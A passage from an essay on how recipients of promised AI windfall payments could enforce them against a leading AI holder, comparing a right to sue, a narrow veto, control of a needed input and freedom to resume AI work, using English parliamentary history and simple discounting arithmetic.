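| Control of a needed input | Lost production | The supplier can demand more than it is owed | Works until the holder replaces or seizes the input |
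| Freedom to resume AI work | A new competitor | Weaker safety limits | Fades as the gap grows |

**A right to sue** would let the public enforce these contracts, even though they are not party to most of them. Since 1999, English law has allowed a person or group to enforce a contract they never signed if the contract names them and says they may. A windfall clause could name every eligible family or, more practically, a body that they elect to sue for them, which would avoid thousands of conflicting cases. Of the four powers, this one burdens an honest holder least because it has little effect unless the holder breaks its word, but it does not strengthen the courts that would have to enforce it.

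**A narrow veto** would require the recipients' consent before the holder could change the payment, the definition of profit or the body that distributes the money. Similarly, a Delaware company usually can't worsen the special rights of one class of shares unless the owners of that class approve. Such a veto would have helped against the step-by-step loosening of OpenAI's profit cap.

A veto that stops a holder from rewriting its promise can't make the holder pay. Cox notes that when the taxes set aside for one of England's loans fell short, Parliament and the king both had to agree to raise more, so either could cause a default by refusing. He thinks Parliament gained more from its power to block new borrowing, because the king wanted new loans. Recipients could likewise ask for a veto over dividends or new data centres that applies only while a payment is overdue.

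The usual complaint about vetoes is *hold-up*, in which someone whose consent is necessary demands a high price for it. Suppose simplifying a company's accounts would save it $50 billion and cost the recipients nothing. The recipients could still demand most of the savings in return for their consent. More vetoes make this worse. If 20 representatives must all agree, and each has a 5% chance of refusing for reasons of their own, the change has only about a 36% chance of passing. A majority vote among the representatives would help, as would a deadline after which an arbitrator decides whether the change does any harm.

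A narrow veto, such as the power to freeze dividends, wouldn't cover safety decisions, so it wouldn't delay the shutdown of a dangerous system. But narrow powers can grow. The English Parliament, for example, used its control of taxes to force out the king's ministers when it disliked their advice. A company that controls AI might fear that recipients who could freeze its dividends would soon want to choose its safety policy too. Clear limits in the contract would reduce that risk, though recipients with enough leverage could demand new terms.

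Recipients who **control a needed input** can enforce a promise without a court. Suppose the holder in the repeated game, which earns 1,000 a year and owes 100 of it, relies on the recipients' electricity for 15% of that income. Cutting off the electricity would cost the holder 150 a year. With next year's dollar worth 90 cents today, a loss of 150 next year counts as 135, which is more than the 100 owed, so the holder should pay. Unlike a fixed fine, the penalty also grows with the holder's income.

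The threat to cut off electricity works only if the holder can't replace it quickly. If replacement took two years, the cut-off would cost the holder about 257 in total, while never paying again would save it 1,000. Replacement would have to take about thirteen years to make paying worthwhile. Few inputs are that hard to replace, and AI that was good at engineering would shorten the time further. Very advanced chip factories might be hard enough to replace for a while, and so might scarce minerals or well-placed land, but a holder with a strong enough army could take any of them.

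The supplier would also lose income by cutting off the holder, so it might hesitate to carry out its threat. Parliament had a similar difficulty. Cox explains that it could hardly cut off the king's money while English soldiers were fighting abroad, so it learned to target individual ministers instead. A country could more easily carry out a threat to slow its deliveries slightly, or to refuse only new orders, than a threat to stop everything.

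**Freedom to resume AI work** suits a country that has limited its own AI programme in return for benefits. International law allows a state to suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously broken, but the two could easily disagree about whether a serious breach had occurred. A better agreement would specify in advance what the country may restart once a payment is, for instance, ninety days late. As with the halted Chinese programme in Justen's example, the threat to resume work would weaken over time unless the country kept its chips and engineers.

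The power to restart AI development after a missed payment poses the greatest safety risk, because the resulting work would probably be rushed and take place between countries that no longer trust each other. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its highest interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agreement could allow a country to restart only a listed part of its programme, with inspectors still present. But limiting the country to safer work would also make the threat of a restart less effective at deterring missed payments.

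### What a large lead would leave

None of these powers would reliably survive if one holder gained a very large lead in AI. Legal powers might fail if judges and lawmakers came to depend on the holder's systems, even before the holder could ignore judges. A country that resumed its AI work several years behind would be little threat to a holder whose own AI was speeding up its research. Control of a physical input would probably last longest, provided the input was outside the holder's territory, slow to replace and easy for its owners to disable.

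A copy of a leading model and the computers to run it would protect recipients better than any of the four, because they would keep the lead from growing so large. But providing them would mean sharing power, which holders have reasons to resist. A recipient has to ask before the lead widens, while the holder still wants something in return. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model are in the same position in a year when they can threaten revolution. If they accept a payment and go home, they may wait a long time for another chance.

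Many recipients never have such a year. The family in Lagos could at most have a right to sue and perhaps a vote for the body that sues on its behalf. Nigeria's government might get more by bargaining together with other countries that have minerals or land to offer. The family would depend on that government to pass the money on, so it would need some power over the government too.
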